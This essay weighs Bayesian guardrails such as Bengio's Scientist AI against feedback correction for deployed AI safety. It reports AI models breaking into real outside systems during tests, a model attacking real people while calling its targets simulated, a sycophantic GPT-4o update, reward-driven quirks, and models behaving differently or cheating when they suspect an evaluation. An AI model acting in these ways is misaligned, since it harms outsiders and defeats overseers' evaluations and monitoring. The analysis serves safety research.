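One response to misspecification is to make the class of theories so large that it must contain the truth. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes this approach for Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts the world but has no goals of its own. It could help human researchers or act as a guardrail for AI agents. Its theories can be any length, but a theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to describe it.

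Bengio and colleagues argue that this approach is safer because it avoids overconfidence. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but under one, an action is harmless, and under the other, it has an 80% chance of causing harm. Ordinary neural network training may settle on either theory. A Bayesian average gives a 40% chance of harm, so the guardrail can block the action. Similarly, when an instruction is ambiguous, the system can reject an action that is dangerous under any sufficiently plausible reading.

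Averaging over the posterior works well if the two theories agree about everything observed so far, because the data then can't favour either. It works less well if they make different predictions and are equally good only on average, like the hypotheses that a fair coin lands heads with probability 0.25 or 0.75. The average is cautious only while the posterior is undecided, and in the coin example it seldom was.

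A very large class of theories also takes time to help. Suppose a third theory, C, matches A on everyday data and gives the right 50% in the rare context, but takes 100 more bits to describe. If each bit halves the prior probability, C starts 69 nats behind A and catches up only after about 43 observations of the rare context, or 43,000 observations in all. A guardrail could take C into account from the start by setting α below about 10⁻³⁰, but it would then have to take into account a vast number of other long theories, including some that predict harm from safe actions.

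According to the proposal, it is an open question whether the Bayesian approach is neutral enough about which class of theories it considers, and the approximation methods the proposal relies on have worked only for short theories in particular domains.

### LawZero's safety case

In 2026, LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, released a formal safety case for the part of Scientist AI that makes predictions. Bengio summed up the idea in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours: "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety." Honesty here means reporting the Bayesian posterior, whatever the effects.

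*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two main features of a predictor's training. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training also never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. A guardrail then withholds any answer that, by the predictor's estimate, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

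Their theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts. The second is the most by which training can multiply that share. They argue that both are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards coordination. For example, a chatbot might need to get 100 unsafe messages past the guardrail for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also stress that neither number in the bound can be computed directly in practice.

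A wrong posterior can produce coordinated errors without any hidden goal. A predictor that has learned theory A will underestimate the harm in the rare context every time, for every user, for the same reason. The theorem measures danger by the posterior, not by the truth, so this doesn't count as a failure, and a predictor that reports 1% counts as perfectly honest.

Bengio and colleagues formally require the model class to contain a correct model, and they support this requirement by pointing out that a computer program can express every known scientific model. They acknowledge that the posterior can be mistaken under misspecification, and that whether it identifies the relevant hazards is "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems." Their argument for accuracy allows a predictor to remain overconfident on rare queries, as long as those queries become rarer with more training.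 They do require training to give some weight to questions about harm, but this only brings the predictor's estimates closer to the posterior probabilities, and in the example the posterior probability is 1%.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise says that its safety case addresses the risk of hidden goals and doesn't by itself cover one-off honest mistakes. The case is therefore evidence that the predictor wouldn't deceive people about harm, but it doesn't show how often an honest predictor would fail to recognize harm.

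### Open problems and possible repairs

The 2024 guardrail paper ends with six open problems, of which the most relevant to misspecification is how to work with theories that describe only part of the world. Bengio and colleagues hope that bounds for such theories could remove the need for a single theory that gets everything right, much as people tell cautious stories about what might go wrong without explaining the whole situation. Infra-Bayesianism offers one way to leave details open, by using sets of distributions.

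Three of the other problems concern computation: how to estimate the posterior, how to find the most cautious plausible theory quickly enough to check each action, and how to allow for errors in a learned estimate that an agent might exploit. Another is how to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something that can be assigned a probability. The last is overcaution, because a simple theory may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from safe actions. One suggested remedy is to have a mentor demonstrate what is safe.

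A coarsened posterior would solve the problem with theories A and B. If the total weight of the data is capped at the equivalent of 100 observations, A's average lead levels off at 0.84 nats, or odds of 2.3 to one, so the guardrail keeps theory B and reports a 50% chance of harm. But with α at 0.0005 and equal priors, the guardrail would also keep any rival that predicts worse than A by up to about 0.076 nats per observation, and no amount of data would remove it. If one of these rivals wrongly predicts harm from a useful action, the agent can never take that action.

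*AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls over the whole system. In the example, a monitor that compared predicted and actual harm in each context could show that theory A was wrong much sooner than updating would. If A were right, two harms in the first four observations of the rare context would have a 1-in-1,700 chance of occurring. But someone would have to think to count that context separately, and the monitor could react only after harm that might be irreversible.

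## The argument that feedback fails more safely, premise by premise

Counting harms in each context is a form of feedback, and it would have exposed theory A's mistake long before Bayesian updating did. This suggests a general argument for relying on measured errors to keep deployed AI systems safe:

1. Deployed AI systems meet situations outside their hypothesis classes.
2. A misspecified posterior gives no warning from within.
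3. An error signal registers trouble whatever its cause.
4. People or controllers can measure the error and correct it before it does serious harm.

If all four premises hold, feedback correction is the safer basis for such a system. The first two hold with some rewording, but the other two fail in some of the cases that matter most.

### Acting on a false picture

*Embedded Agency* supports the first premise by arguing that an agent is too small to hold an exact model of the world it belongs to. Recent accidents also seem to support the premise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open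 internet.

A language model has no written list of hypotheses, though, and it can represent the idea that its targets are real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined a similar incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, had attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Such an attack reaches its targets through software or suppliers they rely on. In simulated replicas of the test, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It could apparently represent the truth, so this isn't misspecification in the strict sense.

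The argument needs only the weaker premise that deployed systems sometimes act on a false picture of their situation, which is hard to dispute.

### Where the warning comes from

The two inspectors illustrate the second premise, since their odds of over a million to one did not show that both hypotheses were false. A Bayesian can object that the model itself provides the warning, since 200 defects is alarming only because the favoured hypothesis predicted about 300. A thermostat's error of two degrees comes with no such prediction to compare it with.

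Someone who favours feedback can accept this, because the warning still comes from comparing a prediction with an outcome, and that comparison is an error signal. The premise then becomes that a posterior gives no warning until something checks its predictions. But this revision weakens the argument. The agent that overrates its ability ends up with results that match its predictions exactly, so checking its prediction errors would give no warning either.

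Asking an AI agent a direct question can sometimes bring out a warning that it leaves out of its reasoning while working, as happened with Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, presumably because these give a monitor an innocent explanation for the behaviour. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a simulation.

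### The candle and the thermostat

In the heated room, integral action compensated for a cold spell and for a heater at half power in the same way, and nobody had to list these problems in advance. The third premise holds for any disturbance that moves the measured variable, but it does not extend to faults in the measurement itself.

Kennaway asked his readers, as an exercise, what happens if someone warms the thermostat with a candle. As with the lamp by the sensor, the reading stays on target while the room gets colder. If it is 0 degrees outside and the candle keeps the sensor 8 degrees warmer than the room, integral action holds the room at 12. The planner who set the heater to 20 units and never looked at a thermometer would have kept the room at 20.

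A model of the room could help someone find the candle. By the model, holding the room at 20 degrees in that weather should take 20 units of heating, but the controller is using only 12. This shortfall doesn't prove there is a candle, because strong sunshine could also explain it, but it gives someone a reason to check, which the error signal does not.

Two of Kennaway's other exercises have similar answers. In one, if a driver brakes and the cruise control doesn't disengage, the car keeps its speed while the accelerator pedal goes down, until something breaks. In the other, doctors in Britain's National Health Service met a waiting-time target by not letting patients book more than four weeks ahead, but the patients waited just as long.

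### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

OpenAI had a similar problem with a measurement in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models by rating their answers with several reward signals and making highly rated answers more likely. An update to its GPT-4o model added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

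Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. No test tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. At the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

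The ratings failed as an error signal because the fault could raise them. But other signs of trouble revealed the fault within days, and OpenAI removed it before fully understanding the cause, much as a thermostat corrects the temperature without identifying the draught. The episode therefore counts against the third premise for one signal, and in favour of feedback for faults that someone can reverse. OpenAI couldn't reverse the effects of any advice that people had already acted on.

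OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger case that took longer, in which its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when it found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 2.75 times as often as it had before GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of the creatures asked for the investigation to include them. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time.

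After GPT-5.4 came out, OpenAI traced the habit of mentioning goblins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit also spread to answers without the personality, and some of the models' own output went back into later training data, creating a feedback loop that increased the error.

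OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, four months after the first clear sighting, and removed the reward from training. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so it had the habit too, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool Codex to suppress it. The habit was harmless, and mentions of goblins are easy to count once someone thinks to do it, but a slight tendency to reassure people who should be worried would be much harder to find.

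### Models that suspect a test

Developers also measure models' behavior before release, and models increasingly take this into account. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技.

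A model can suspect a test without behaving differently, but there is some evidence that suspicion does change behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single artificial task.

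Anthropic looked for the same thing inside Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, it found that the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Someone who knew that the candle added 8 degrees could subtract 8 from the reading, but nobody can subtract an offset whose size and sign are unknown.

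More realistic tests would help. AISI built a tool that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and it substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. But realism doesn't solve every measurement problem. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, and notes that a model can appear to complete a difficult task when it has instead exploited the task or its environment.

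### Harm that nobody can undo

The sycophancy rollback is good evidence for the fourth premise, but Anthropic's break-ins took longer to find. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three, which the company disclosed in July 2026. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January, was discovered only after Anthropic found that set in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

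A long delay also limits how strongly a feedback loop can respond without becoming unstable, as it did at the waterworks. Shortening the delay eases this limit but doesn't help with harm that is permanent as soon as it occurs.

Engineers who build feedback systems for dangerous machines try to prevent such harm at the design stage rather than correct it afterwards. *At least it's an ethos?* contrasts the habit in AI of building first and aiming to "patch bugs as they come" with control theory, where safety comes first in designing an aeroplane or anything else that can fail catastrophically. The good record of feedback in engineering probably owes a lot to this design work, so that record is weak support for deploying an AI system first and correcting it later.

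A rough calculation shows how much irreversible harm matters. Suppose an ordinary fault costs 1 per step, and feedback ends it after 20 steps instead of 1,000, which saves 980. With probability p, the fault is instead irreversible and costs a million, and feedback comes too late to help. A predictive guard, which checks actions before they happen, would catch half of the irreversible faults but do nothing about the others. The guard is worth more than feedback if

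500,000p > 980(1 − p)

which holds once p is above about 0.2%. The expected cost per fault is then:

| Chance that the fault is irreversible | Neither | Feedback only | Guard only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 1,100 | 120 | 1,050 | 70 |
| 0.2% | 2,998 | 2,020 | 1,998 | 1,020 |
| 1% | 10,990 | 10,020 | 5,990 | 5,020 |

Faster feedback would add little, since cutting the 20 steps to one saves at most another 19.

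These numbers are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If an irreversible fault cost 10,000 instead of a million, the guard would be worth more than feedback only when p exceeded 16%. If the cost stayed at a million but a bad model let the guard catch only one irreversible fault in 100, the threshold would be 9%. A guard that blocked 1,000 harmless actions for every fault, at a cost of 1 each, would raise the original threshold to 0.4%.

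So the fourth premise holds for faults that people can notice in time and reverse. For other faults, even a mediocre prediction can be more useful than excellent correction.

### The case for Bayesian caution

The opposite argument starts from this weakness:

1. Some harms are irreversible, so something has to judge an action before it happens.
2. Judging it in advance takes a prediction, because there is no error to measure yet.
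3. A Bayesian prediction takes account of every theory that the data leave plausible.
4. A system that blocks an action if any plausible theory predicts serious harm errs on the side of safety.

On this view, Bayesian caution is the safer basis.

Bengio and colleagues support the first premise with the precautionary principle, which they apply to severe risks of unknown likelihood. Their main concern is an irreversible loss of human control over AI agents. They point out that people have already applied the principle to gain-of-function research in biology and to geoengineering. But holding back can also do permanent harm, for example to patients who die waiting for a treatment, so the principle doesn't settle every case.

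The second premise seems right for a harm that has never occurred. But developers can often measure errors on a small scale first, through near misses, simulations and pilot programs. This only works if the trial resembles real use, which is harder to ensure when the model can detect a trial.

The third premise is the weakest. The posterior can give almost no weight to the theory that is right about the danger, as happened to theory B when theory A did slightly better on everyday data. Bengio and colleagues expect their Scientist AI to become safer and more accurate with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. But if the hypothesis class is wrong, that solution can be wrong too, and more computation then brings the system closer to a wrong answer.

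Computation is a separate problem. Recht writes in *At least it's an ethos?* that once a planner must account for uncertain measurements, finding the best plan is "at best PSPACE-complete or at worst undecidable". PSPACE-complete means that no known method is fast on all large problems, and undecidable means that no program can solve them all. A system described as planning this way is therefore doing something else, and nobody can be sure what. This applies less to a guard that judges one action at a time, though such a guard also has to approximate its posterior.

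The fourth premise is that blocking an action is safe. This is usually true, but sometimes the blocked action is a repair. A guard that predicted trouble from any sudden change to a service with 500 million weekly users could have delayed OpenAI's rollback. Blocking can also be dangerous when a system has to keep running, as an aircraft's engine control does in mid-flight.

### Combining a guard with measured correction

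The table suggests using both, and many developers already do something similar. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats, and covers monitoring after the fact as well as measures that block actions, such as isolated computing environments and reviews of proposed code changes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models now commonly monitor an agent's actions, its reasoning or both, and that a core use of monitors is to block actions before they cause harm.

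A fuller version might work like this:

1. For each kind of action, people compare how long the harm would take to become permanent with how long they would need to notice and correct it.
2. If the harm would become permanent first, a guard has to approve the action. It uses the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory, as in Bengio and colleagues' guardrail.
3. Other actions go ahead, and measured errors correct the system afterwards, much as adaptive conformal inference corrects its intervals.
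4. People review a random sample of the guard's decisions, including the actions it blocked.

Without the last step, the guard would get no feedback on its false alarms, because a blocked action has no outcome. Developers should also keep at least one measure of behaviour out of training, so that the model isn't rewarded for improving it. In the GPT-4o case, the expert testers' impressions were such a measure, and OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on testers' impressions even when the numbers look good.

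The guard can share the agent's blind spots, particularly if both are language models trained on similar data. The sorting in the first step can also go wrong, which is a good reason not to let agents do it. Almost everything is reversible in a simulation, so an agent that wrongly believed it was in one would have classed its attacks on real people as safe to try.

It is also a reason to add limits that don't depend on anyone's predictions. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what AISI changed before resuming most of its work: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests. A blocked connection stops an attack whether or not the agent believes its targets are real, but somebody has to configure the block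 correctly, and in Anthropic's tests the configuration was wrong.
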